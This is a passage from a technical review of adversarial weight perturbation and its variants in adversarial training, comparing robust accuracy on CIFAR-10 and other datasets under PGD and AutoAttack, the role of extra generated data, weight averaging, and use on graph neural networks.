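In the two-image example from the description of AWP's training step, the easier image had a loss of 0.241 and the harder one 0.554. With a threshold of 0.3, only the easier image determines the shift. Its loss rises to 0.244 and the harder image's loss falls to 0.550, the reverse of what happened under AWP. The average loss hardly changes. The shift is now the worst one for the images the network fits best, rather than for the whole batch.

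The threshold also delays the perturbation. Early in training, most attacked images have losses above 1.7, so the method often leaves the weights unchanged. Later, its ten weight steps bring the total to as many as 21 gradient computations per batch, compared with 12 for AWP. Test robustness kept rising until about seven steps, whereas AWP gained almost nothing from extra steps. The extra steps may help because the set of images under the threshold changes as the weights move.

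### Do low-loss images cause robust overfitting?

The same group, Yu, Han and colleagues, looked for the cause of robust overfitting in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022). They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with input perturbation bounds from 0 to 10/255. Most training images had a low loss at small bounds, where robust overfitting did not occur, while at large bounds some images had a low loss and others a high loss.

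At the usual input perturbation bound of 8/255, removing high-loss images from around epoch 100 did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing low-loss images from the start did. Images whose loss fell after the first cut in the learning rate caused most of the overfitting, compared with images that already had a low loss before the cut.

Dropping an image when its loss falls below a threshold amounts to early stopping for that image, because the network can't keep fitting it, regardless of the image's content. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fitting attacked images past some point is harmful, but it does not show that particular images cause the harm.

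Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise, meaning that some images no longer suit their labels after the attack. Such images should have a high loss until the network memorizes them, so they could be the ones whose loss fell after the learning rate cut. If so, removing high-loss images at that point should have helped, but it didn't. The label-noise explanation can hold only if many of the mislabelled images had a moderate loss by then.

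Removing images shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues instead raised the loss of images whose loss fell below a threshold, which was 1.5 on CIFAR-10. One version scales each of these losses up to the threshold, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate for those images. The other computes a weight perturbation from those images, almost exactly as in Robust Weight Perturbation. These are the best-checkpoint robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10.

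| Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.57 | 52.13 |
| Loss scaling on low-loss images | 64.73 | 35.00 |
| Weight shift from low-loss images | 62.50 | 54.65 |

Loss scaling raises accuracy by nine points under PGD-20 but lowers it by 17 under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues used it only to test their explanation of overfitting, and they attribute the drop under AutoAttack to a weakness against attacks that rescale the network's scores. Loss scaling also nearly eliminated the decline late in training under both attacks, with accuracy under AutoAttack falling 0.5 points from the best checkpoint to the last. A small difference between these checkpoints therefore does not show that a network is robust.

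### Why PGD overstates the gains

Robust Weight Perturbation has a milder form of the same problem. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, for plain adversarial training and TRADES. C&W, an attack named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, raises the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct one.

| Training | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
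| Plain | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 |
| Plain + AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 |
| Plain + Robust Weight Perturbation | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 |
| TRADES + AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 |
| TRADES + Robust Weight Perturbation | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 |

With the plain loss, the gain over AWP is 4.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.8 under C&W. Accuracy is still 62.87% when PGD runs for 100 steps instead of 20, so the number of steps is not the problem, and PGD is probably maximizing the wrong loss for attacking this model.

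PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x(z_j-z_y)$$

where z_j is the score for class j, p_j is its probability and y is the correct class. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class scores 1, its closest rival 0.9 and the eight other classes 0. The rival then has only 24% of the pull, and the rest goes to classes the image is unlikely to reach. If all the scores were ten times as large, the predictions would be the same, but the rival would have 99.9% of the pull. A network with small, even scores can therefore look robust to PGD because the attack spreads its effort. C&W always aims at the strongest rival, and AutoAttack includes a component that tries wrong classes one at a time.

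Methods that stop the network from lowering an image's loss below 1.5 or 1.7 encourage this kind of low confidence, which probably explains much of the difference. This fits Ye and colleagues' rerun of AWP, in which targeted attacks removed a third to a half of the gain measured with PGD.

At least part of the improvement appears to be real. In the TRADES rows, the gain over AWP is larger under C&W (2.2 points) than under PGD-20 (1.3 points), and natural accuracy rises by 1.6 points.

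For the plain loss, *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) lists Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP) at 54.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and AWP at 54.04%, both figures taken from earlier publications. RWP's gain over AWP is therefore about 0.6 points under AutoAttack, compared with 4.3 points under PGD-20. Its natural accuracy is 1.2 points higher than AWP's.

### Adding the distance to the decision boundary

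*Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2024) starts from geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), an earlier method whose accuracy differs even more between attacks. GAIRAT counts how many PGD steps an attack needs to fool the network on an image. Images that need few steps lie close to the decision boundary, and GAIRAT gives them more weight in the training loss. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT reached 63.28% accuracy under PGD-10 and 29.99% under AutoAttack.

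Moving the same image weights from the training loss to the computation of the weight shift gave 55.27% accuracy under PGD-10 and 50.17% under AutoAttack. The loss landscape also became flatter, and the paper attributes GAIRAT's failure to a sharp minimum. But the change both added a weight perturbation and removed the uneven weighting from the training loss. Yu and colleagues' loss scaling also weights the training loss unevenly and fails similarly, so the weighting itself may be the cause. Running GAIRAT's weighted loss with ordinary AWP would separate the two explanations.

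Before normalization, an image that the network already misclassifies gets a weight of nearly 1 in this scheme, one that falls after six of ten PGD steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets 0.0003. The shift therefore comes from easily fooled images, which Robust Weight Perturbation tends to leave out, and the network began to overfit after about 120 epochs. The finished method, geometry-aware weight perturbation, averages this weight with a second one that favours low-loss images:

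$$\frac{1}{m-1}\left(1-\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{\ell_j}}\right)$$

where m is the batch size. Since e^ℓ is one over the probability of the correct class, this weight is nearly equal for all images except the worst. In a batch of 128, suppose one image gives the correct class a probability of 0.1% and the others 50%. The first image gets about a fifth of the usual weight, and the others are almost unaffected. So in practice the formula turns down a few very badly classified images, where Robust Weight Perturbation cuts off everything above a threshold.

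The paper's ablation reports AutoAttack scores for each part separately, and they are in line with those of WideResNet-34-10, the network in its main comparison. The boundary weight alone reached 54.56%, about the same as AWP at 54.64%. The low-loss weight alone reached 55.94%, slightly above Robust Weight Perturbation at 55.53%. Combining the two raised robustness further, while favouring images far from the boundary lowered it. Most of the gain over AWP thus comes from reducing the weight of the worst-classified images, which agrees with the Robust Weight Perturbation experiments.

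The AWP and Robust Weight Perturbation scores differ from the published ones and seem to come from new training runs. If so, they are independent confirmation that Robust Weight Perturbation does better, here by 0.9 points.

### Protecting the most vulnerable images

Li and Spratling think the earlier methods favour the wrong images. They measure an image's vulnerability by how much the attack raises its loss. In plain adversarial training, this rise becomes increasingly uneven across images. At the most robust checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18, the network misclassified about 20% of the training images when they were attacked within the usual bound, while about half kept their predicted class even at twice the bound. They conclude that images which resist attack are already over-regularized and need no further regularization.

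Their method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), computes the weight shift from the whole batch, as AWP does. It then adds a penalty for changes in the network's scores:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\omega_i\,\big\|f_{w+v}(x_i')-f_w(x_i)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Each image's weight ω_i depends on its vulnerability rank in the batch, falling in equal steps from 1 for the most vulnerable image to 1/m for the least. The penalty compares the prediction for the altered image under shifted weights with the prediction for the natural image under the original weights. TRADES with AWP makes both predictions at the shifted weights, so it does not directly penalize score changes caused by the weight shift alone.

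Li and Spratling tested these parts by adding them to an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 and training it for 40 more epochs. The scores are for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Added during the 40 epochs | Robust accuracy | Extra time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting network) | 53.42 | – |
| Score penalty only | 54.50 | 6% |
| Weight perturbation only | 55.26 | 9% |
| Both, all images weighted equally | 56.20 | not reported |
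| Both, weighted by vulnerability (ISEAT) | 56.46 | 18% |

Weighting the images by vulnerability adds only 0.26 points, and the standard deviations of the two scores are 0.19 and 0.14. The gain could easily be noise, although Li and Spratling call it considerable. Combining a score penalty with a weight perturbation matters more than the choice of images. The weights used for the penalty's reference prediction also matter. Making both predictions at the shifted weights, as TRADES with AWP does, gave 55.82%.

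ISEAT also conflicts less with Robust Weight Perturbation than it appears to, because Robust Weight Perturbation chooses images to compute the weight shift, while ISEAT chooses images for the penalty. A method could compute the shift from low-loss images and apply the strongest penalty to vulnerable ones, and neither set of experiments rules this out.

ISEAT also reduced the late decline under AutoAttack from 5.2 points to 0.4 on this network. On a PreAct ResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack robustness from 25.12% to 28.17% on CIFAR-100, though natural accuracy fell three points. On SVHN, it raised robustness from 47.48% to 54.04%, and natural accuracy rose slightly. These comparisons are with plain adversarial training, so part of each gain would come from AWP alone.

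### AutoAttack gains side by side

The next table compares each variant with AWP on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-34-10 scores under AutoAttack.

| Variant and source of the scores | AWP | Variant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Weight Perturbation, published scores | 54.04 | 54.61 | 0.6 |
| Robust Weight Perturbation, geometry-aware paper | 54.64 | 55.53 | 0.9 |
| Low-loss weight alone, geometry-aware paper | 54.64 | 55.94 | 1.3 |
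| ISEAT, against AWP's published score | 54.04 | 56.54 | 2.5 |
| ISEAT, against weight perturbation in the same fine-tuning | 55.26 | 56.46 | 1.2 |

AWP's score ranges from 54.04% to 55.26% here, and Ye and colleagues got 53.51% in their rerun. This 1.75-point spread comes from differences in training recipe and is larger than most of the gains. A variant's score therefore means little unless the same researchers also trained AWP with the same recipe. In the ISEAT rows, more than half of the apparent 2.5-point gain disappears when the baseline uses the same recipe. The remaining gains are about as large as those from adding randomized training or S2O to AWP in most settings.

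Except for Robust Weight Perturbation, each variant's scores come from the team that proposed it, which chose settings that suited its own method. For instance, ISEAT's settings came from a grid search, and its γ on CIFAR-10 is 0.007, between AWP's two usual values.

### Perturbing some layers more than others

AWP gives each layer the same relative limit. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) vary this limit across layers in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, though they study catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial training, not robust overfitting. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 at a bound of 16/255 and measured how sensitive the loss was to random shifts in individual layers. The early layers were more stable than the later ones before catastrophic overfitting, but during it they became sharp first and ended up the sharpest.

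The early layers had also come to depend on their largest weights. When Lin and colleagues deleted the largest 10% of weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network, its accuracy against one-step attacks fell by 22 points, while its accuracy against PGD rose to 2.65%. Deleting large weights in late layers had less effect. Lin and colleagues call these dependencies pseudo-robust shortcuts because they protect only against the one-step attack used in training.

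Their method, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), concentrates the shift in the early layers. For layer l of L, the relative size is

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\right)$$

In an 18-layer network, LAP gives the first layer the full β, the second 35% of it, the ninth 8% and the last about 0.5%. LAP also deliberately skips the final step of AWP, which removes the shifts from the weights, so they accumulate. Shifts that persist break up the shortcuts more effectively. LAP computes the shifts for images and weights from the same gradient, so it adds only 7% to the time of one-step training.

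Lin and colleagues tuned β separately for each alternative below, all on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The scores are from the end of 30 epochs.

| Weight perturbation in one-step training | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original AWP | 88.47 | 0.00 |
| AWP with accumulated shifts, same size in every layer | 30.00 | 12.53 |
| LAP with random instead of worst-case directions | 53.87 | 11.22 |
| LAP | 64.83 | 15.69 |

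AWP does not prevent the collapse. Accumulating the weight shifts does, and concentrating them in early layers recovers 35 points of natural accuracy. At the usual bound of 8/255, two of the three one-step baselines did not collapse, and LAP raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. Ten-step training was still more robust. LAP also needs tuning for each task, with β between 0.001 and 0.48 depending on the baseline and the bound.

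These experiments give little reason to expect a similar gain in multi-step training, where the shortcuts that models learn against one-step attacks don't arise. Perturbing fewer layers would also save little computation there, because the weight step is already a small part of the total. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) saves computation in ordinary training by perturbing only layers selected by their gradient norms.

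### When to start

Robust overfitting mostly begins after the first cut in the learning rate, so a method could wait until then to perturb the weights. Robust Weight Perturbation does roughly this through its threshold. ISEAT perturbs the weights from the start but applies its score penalty only after the first cut, because using it at a learning rate of 0.1 lowered both natural and robust accuracy. Li and Spratling attribute the drop to over-regularization. On SVHN, where the initial rate is 0.01, they apply the penalty throughout training.

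A fine-tuning experiment with ISEAT offers indirect evidence that weight perturbation is unnecessary early in training. It starts from a network trained without weight perturbation, then adds both the perturbation and the penalty for 40 epochs at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. The fine-tuned network reaches 56.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 56.54% for the full 200-epoch ISEAT run, which perturbs the weights from the first epoch. The difference is well within the spread of repeated runs. However, fine-tuning had the advantage of 40 extra epochs, and the fine-tuned network's natural accuracy was 0.4 points lower.

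Starting late would also save some computation and might reduce the underfitting that Xu and Zhang suspect in AWP. A fair test would fix the total number of epochs and start ordinary AWP at, say, epochs 0, 50, 100 and 150. It could also include the gradual increase in perturbation size that Jacobson and colleagues used. If the runs that start at epochs 0 and 100 reached the same peak robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the early weight perturbations would be unnecessary, and AWP's gain at the peak would have to come from the few epochs around the learning rate cut.

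## Does it still help when there is much more training data?

AWP probably helps much less when the training set is much larger. It mainly stops a network from overfitting the attacked training images, and several hundred thousand extra images already do that. In the main direct test, from 2020, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only half a percentage point when training included 500,000 extra images. The recipes that later set records on CIFAR-10 relied on extra images, larger networks and weight averaging. No published experiment seems to test AWP with millions of training images.

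### Why extra data should shrink the benefit

The one-weight valley from the first section gives a rough idea. Its test loss at the training minimum is as²/2, where a is the curvature and s is the distance between the training and test valleys. AWP tends to find valleys with a lower a, while extra data reduces s. If s shrinks like an ordinary sampling error, in proportion to 1/√n for n images, going from 50,000 to 550,000 images divides s² by 11. With a = 100 and s = 0.1 at 50,000 images, the test loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.045. A flatter valley could then reduce the test loss by at most 0.045, compared with almost 0.5 before.

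AWP's drawback does not shrink in the same way, because the weight perturbation still keeps the network from reaching the weights where the adversarial loss is lowest. So the best perturbation size γ should fall as the amount of training data grows. The toy case assumes that the extra images come from the same distribution as the test images, which is only roughly true in practice.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured how much extra data it takes to remove robust overfitting. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. The extra images came from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the experiment added no new photographs.

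Every epoch had 50,000 images, so a larger pool meant fewer repeats and no extra training time. About 15,000 of the images were real and 35,000 generated, but for pools above one million the real share was 20%. The repeats in the table are calculated from these settings, and the other columns show robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Uses of each generated image | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
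|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 3 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | fewer than 1 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The late decline in robust test accuracy shrinks from 9.1 points to 0.8 with 200,000 generated images and disappears with 500,000. This fits the explanation that robust overfitting comes from memorization, since a network has less chance to memorize an image that it trains on only 28 times. As the pool grows, robust accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images, which narrows the gap between them.

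With 500,000 extra training images, robust accuracy no longer declines late in training, so AWP has no decline to prevent. AWP could still raise peak robust accuracy, as it does by 1.4 to 3.1 points on wide networks without extra data. But if part of that gain comes from preventing memorization before the peak, extra data should reduce the gain too.

Stutz and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the effects of AWP and extra unlabelled data overlap, since both gave nearly the same training robustness and flatness in random directions. But the network trained with extra data was 5.4 points more robust on test images, so extra data has a benefit beyond the looser fit and flat loss that AWP aims for.

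### The 2020 test with 500,000 images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tests AWP on two methods that use extra data. RST adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set. The pre-training method trains the network on ImageNet, then fine-tunes it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The table compares them with TRADES, which uses no extra data. All runs with AWP used γ = 0.005.

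| Method | Network | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, AWP | Change in natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08 | 56.17 | +0.71 |
| Pre-training | WideResNet-28-10 | 54.92 | 57.39 | +0.44 |
| RST | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53 | 60.05 | −1.44 |

TRADES and RST used different networks, so their gains of 3.1 and 0.5 points are not directly comparable. Pre-training used the same architecture as RST and gained 2.5 points, so the smaller network is unlikely to be the reason RST gained so little. More likely, RST gained less because it mixes in the extra images throughout training, while the pre-trained network is fine-tuned on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which leaves room for overfitting.

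Wu and colleagues took the plain methods' scores from a leaderboard, so a different training recipe could account for some of RST's half-point gain. The gain under PGD-20 was 1.1 points, but accuracy against a single-step attack fell from 69.60% to 67.94%, and natural accuracy also fell. The average of natural accuracy and AutoAttack robustness dropped from 74.6% to 74.2%, so by that measure AWP made RST slightly worse.

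These losses may mean that γ was too large for the bigger dataset. Wu and colleagues compared values of γ only on a small network without extra data, and *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* took its γ for RST, 0.005, from their work. A smaller γ might have kept the gain in robustness with a smaller loss in natural accuracy.

### Which techniques keep their value

Comparison with other training techniques shows whether a shrinking gain is normal. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks and tested several techniques with and without 500,000 extra photographs. Adding the photographs to plain adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 7.6 points, from 50.8% to 58.4%.

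The first three rows of the next table come from their experiments. The CutMix row combines results from two later papers. CutMix replaces a patch of each training image with a patch from another image. The CutMix score with extra data comes from a network trained on one million generated images. The AWP row uses the TRADES and RST results above.

| Technique | Gain without extra images | Gain with extra images |
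|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss instead of the plain loss | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Weight averaging | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| CutMix, with weight averaging | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| AWP, with the TRADES loss | 3.1 | 0.5 |

AWP and CutMix, which mainly reduce overfitting, lose most or all of their gain when there is much more training data. Weight averaging loses about half of its gain, while changing the loss or activation function helps about as much as it does without the extra data. S2O, which penalizes correlations between weights, gained only 0.4 points on a network that already trained on a million generated images. The AWP and CutMix rows combine results from different recipes, so they are evidence for the pattern but not for exactly how much gain is lost.

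### What the record-setting recipes used

Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 to 2023 came from a few closely related recipes. The table gives their AutoAttack scores at the usual bound of 8/255 and includes the RST results for comparison. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, more than seven times as many as a WideResNet-28-10.

| Recipe | Extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
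|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 500,000 photographs | 59.53 | – |
| RST with AWP | 500,000 photographs | 60.05 | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | 62.80 | 65.88 |
| DeepMind follow-up, 2021 | 100 million generated | 63.38 | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 or 50 million generated | 67.31 | 70.69 |

Gowal and colleagues combined the TRADES loss, the SiLU activation, weight averaging and larger networks. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, the attack, the batch size, label smoothing and the penalty on large weights, but did not test AWP. With the smaller network, their recipe scored 2.75 points higher than RST with AWP. Part of that difference came from how they used the extra data. Selecting the unlabelled photographs again with a different classifier added 0.7 points in a separate test, and raising their share of each batch from half to 70% added about one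 point.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, looked for similar gains without external data. They trained a WideResNet-70-16 with TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and CutMix, and it reached 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. They cite the AWP paper but do not use AWP in this recipe.

*Improving Robustness Using Generated Data*, the 2021 follow-up in the table and a baseline for Wang and colleagues, used 100 million training images from an earlier type of diffusion model. With a better generator, Wang and colleagues nearly matched its WideResNet-28-10 result using only one million images (63.35% against 63.38%).

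The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. When Wang and colleagues stopped the generator after 5 denoising steps instead of 20, the images looked less like real ones by a standard measure, and robust accuracy dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%. Their recipe also used TRADES, weight averaging and label smoothing. Their comparison tables include AWP only as an older result without generated data.

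These results held the top places on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their AutoAttack scores. When Wang and colleagues published their paper in February 2023, all the top-ranked CIFAR models without external datasets had been trained on images from the earlier generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes another use for diffusion models, in which classifiers are trained to align their internal features with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent gains across settings and datasets.

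AWP remained in use for training without extra data. For example, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) builds its augmentation method, DAJAT, on TRADES with AWP. The large-data recipes leave out AWP, but their main experiments do not test it, so its absence is not evidence that it fails with more data.

### Does weight averaging do the same job?

Weight averaging might replace AWP because both appear to produce flatter solutions. It keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

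$$\bar w\leftarrow\tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

At test time the network uses w̄. This averaged copy does not affect training, so averaging needs no extra gradient computations, only memory for a second set of weights.

The worked example of an AWP training step shows how AWP and weight averaging could complement each other. In the narrow valley, AWP made the weight jump back and forth between −0.02 and +0.02 around the minimum at zero. An average of the weights with τ = 0.995 would stay within 0.0001 of that minimum. Averaging therefore finds the centre of whichever valley training has reached, but only AWP can move training to another valley, because it changes the updates themselves. In this simple picture, AWP would steer training to a gentler valley and averaging would remove the jitter that AWP adds.

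Rebuffi and colleagues instead argue that weight averaging helps because it works like an ensemble, a group of networks that combine their predictions. If the network's output changes almost linearly over small distances in weight space, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions of the saved copies. To check whether copies from a single run differ enough for this to help, they compared three from one CutMix run. The copies had about the same robust accuracy, but on average each made 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that neither of the other two made.

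An ensemble works best when its members are about equally good, but robust overfitting makes later copies worse than earlier ones. With the usual random crops, the WideResNet-28-10 overfitted, and averaging raised its robust accuracy only from 53.66% to 54.44%. With CutMix, the model did not overfit, and averaging raised its robust accuracy from about 52.5% to 57.5%. The best τ with random crops was 0.9925, which averages over roughly the last 130 updates, or a little more than one epoch, whereas with CutMix averaging over a longer period always helped.

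One of the paper's results doesn't fit this explanation. Without any augmentation, where overfitting should be worst, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. So averaging can also help a network that overfits badly, at least when its robust accuracy is low without averaging.

Weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues used it in all the runs in the first table, and the run without generated images still lost nine points after its peak. With τ = 0.995 and batches of 512 images, the average covers about the last 200 updates, or two epochs. The decline lasted roughly 300 epochs, so by the end the average consisted entirely of overfitted weights. AWP removed nearly all of the decline on a small network, so weight averaging is not a substitute for it when there are only 50,000 images.

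With extra data, AWP and weight averaging each add less than a point. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging still improved robustness after 500,000 extra images had removed robust overfitting. An ensemble effect would explain this, because it does not depend on overfitting. AWP has no ensemble effect, so its gain may shrink more than averaging's as the data grow.

It is unclear whether the gains add up, because none of these experiments uses both methods in one run. The closest comparison is between separate experiments on WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, all with the TRADES loss. AWP reached 56.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe reached 55.13% with weight averaging and random crops, and 58.09% with CutMix in place of the crops, both under a slightly stricter set of attacks. Their networks also used SiLU and trained for twice as many epochs, so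 the difference of about one point between AWP and averaging is only a rough guide.

### What AWP costs next to more data or a larger network

AWP adds about 8% to training time, much less than the other ways of improving robustness. The table compares each method's approximate added training time and robustness gain under AutoAttack, all on CIFAR-10. The rows on training length use a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images and compare the last checkpoint of each run.

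| Change | Extra training cost | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| AWP added to RST | About 8% | 0.5 |
| Weight averaging, 500,000 extra images | Almost none | 0.7 |
| 800 epochs instead of 400 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 1,600 epochs instead of 800 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 2,400 epochs instead of 1,600 | 50% | 0.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of 28-10, one million images | More than seven times the weights | 2.2 |

In Wang and colleagues' setup, adding generated images does not lengthen an epoch, but a network needs many more epochs to benefit from them fully. Their best WideResNet-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs instead of the usual 200. Generating the images also takes computation. For the one-million-image pool, they generated five million images at 20 denoising steps each, or 100 million steps in total, and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Other researchers can reuse the images.

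Larger networks also take longer to train. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached its peak performance after an hour and a quarter on 32 Google TPU cores, and their WideResNet-70-16 after four hours. Training the smaller network with 500,000 extra images took about two hours, so AWP would have added roughly ten minutes.

If AWP still added half a point with millions of images, it would be worth the extra compute. Using that compute for 8% more epochs would add only about 0.2 points, since going from 400 to 800 epochs adds 1.8. By 1,600 epochs, further training adds almost nothing. The extra compute is therefore a poor reason to leave AWP out of a large recipe. The more serious worry is that AWP might reduce robustness.

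### What a test at current data sizes would need

AWP could reduce robustness with large datasets because the network may underfit, or fail to learn all it could from the data. Wang and colleagues found that their networks were still improving after 400 epochs with 20 million generated images, and they suggest that a WideResNet-28-10 has too little capacity to use all the images. Perturbing the weights would make the images even harder to fit. CutMix, which also makes training harder, lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81% with one million generated images. AWP might still help a larger network with spare capacity, since without extra data it reduces natural accuracy less in wide networks than in small ones.

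A controlled experiment would train the same network with and without AWP, and with and without weight averaging, on training sets of different sizes. It should try several values of γ below 0.005, because the best value probably falls as the data grows. One million generated images and a WideResNet-28-10 would be a practical start. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points under AutoAttack over five runs of that setup, so a few runs per setting would be enough to detect a gain of half a point. Repeating the test with a WideResNet-70-16 would show whether capacity is the limit.

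How much AWP can help depends on more than the number of training images. ImageNet has about 1.3 million, yet Rice and colleagues found their largest case of robust overfitting on it. With a thousand classes, ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Adding images from a generator trained only on this dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, a far smaller gain than on CIFAR-10. Adding images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, but that amounts to using external data. AWP may therefore still be useful on datasets with many classes, where neither the original images nor generated ones are enough to prevent overfitting.

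## Does it work on graphs, text and other data?

AWP also helps outside image classification, but usually by only one to three points, and the name often refers to a somewhat different method. On graphs and in some text competitions, practitioners perturb the weights without attacking the inputs, so the method is closer to SAM and mainly improves ordinary accuracy. Researchers working on text classifiers and brain signals have perturbed both weights and inputs, as in the original method. Robustness improved in most of their comparisons, but they did not report how much results varied between runs.

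### Graphs: why the weight shift can stop training

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer updates a node's features by mixing in those of its neighbours. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, tested AWP on three graphs. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, Citeseer has 3,327 papers in six, and Polblogs has 1,222 political blogs in two. Training uses the whole graph but the labels of only 10% of the nodes.

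This training has no input adversary, so the weight shift raises the loss on the unmodified graph. As in the image version, each layer's shift is limited to γ times the layer's own norm, but the useful values of γ are far larger, from 0.5 to 2.5 instead of 0.005. The shift is the raw gradient, scaled down only where it exceeds the limit, so it can be much shorter than the limit.

Plain AWP failed when the limit γ was this large. On a toy problem with 200 points that a straight line can separate, a two-layer network reached 97% accuracy at γ = 0.5. At γ = 2.5, the training loss hardly moved and accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. On the real graphs with γ = 20, the gradient nearly vanished after about 20 epochs on Cora and Citeseer and 80 on Polblogs.

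Wu, Bojchevski and Huang attribute this to exploding scores. A shift can multiply a layer's norm by up to 1+γ, so at γ = 2.5 the scores of a two-layer network can grow about twelvefold. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then assigns nearly all the probability to one class, and the gradient becomes tiny.

This explanation is incomplete. With cross-entropy, the gradient is tiny only when the network confidently favours the correct class, and the weight perturbation is chosen to cause wrong answers, which produce large gradients when they are confident. Another mechanism probably contributes. With γ above 1, the perturbation can cancel a layer's weights or reverse their signs. Because the limit on the perturbation shrinks with the weights, weights near zero are the safest, and a two-layer network with both layers near zero has almost no gradient. The toy network's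 prediction scores stayed around zero, which fits this mechanism better than one based on exploding scores.

### Weighting and truncation

The proposed fix, weighted truncated AWP, has two parts. Truncation means shifting only some layers, in this case the first of two. Weighting mixes the shifted loss with the ordinary one:

$$\min_w\ \big\{\lambda\,L(w+v)+(1-\lambda)\,L(w)\big\}$$

Here L is the loss on the labelled nodes, v is the shift and λ is between 0 and 1. The ordinary loss still provides a gradient when the shifted loss does not. λ also sets how much flatness counts, since the expression equals L(w) plus λ times the rise in loss caused by the shift.

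The table gives accuracy on Cora, where a network without weight perturbation scored 84.14%.

| Version | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AWP | 84.23 | 41.19 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| Truncated only | 84.23 | 82.45 | 60.29 | 29.19 |
| Weighted only, λ = 0.5 | 84.20 | 84.63 | 84.32 | 83.62 |
| Weighted and truncated, λ = 0.7 | 84.15 | 85.00 | 85.16 | 84.66 |

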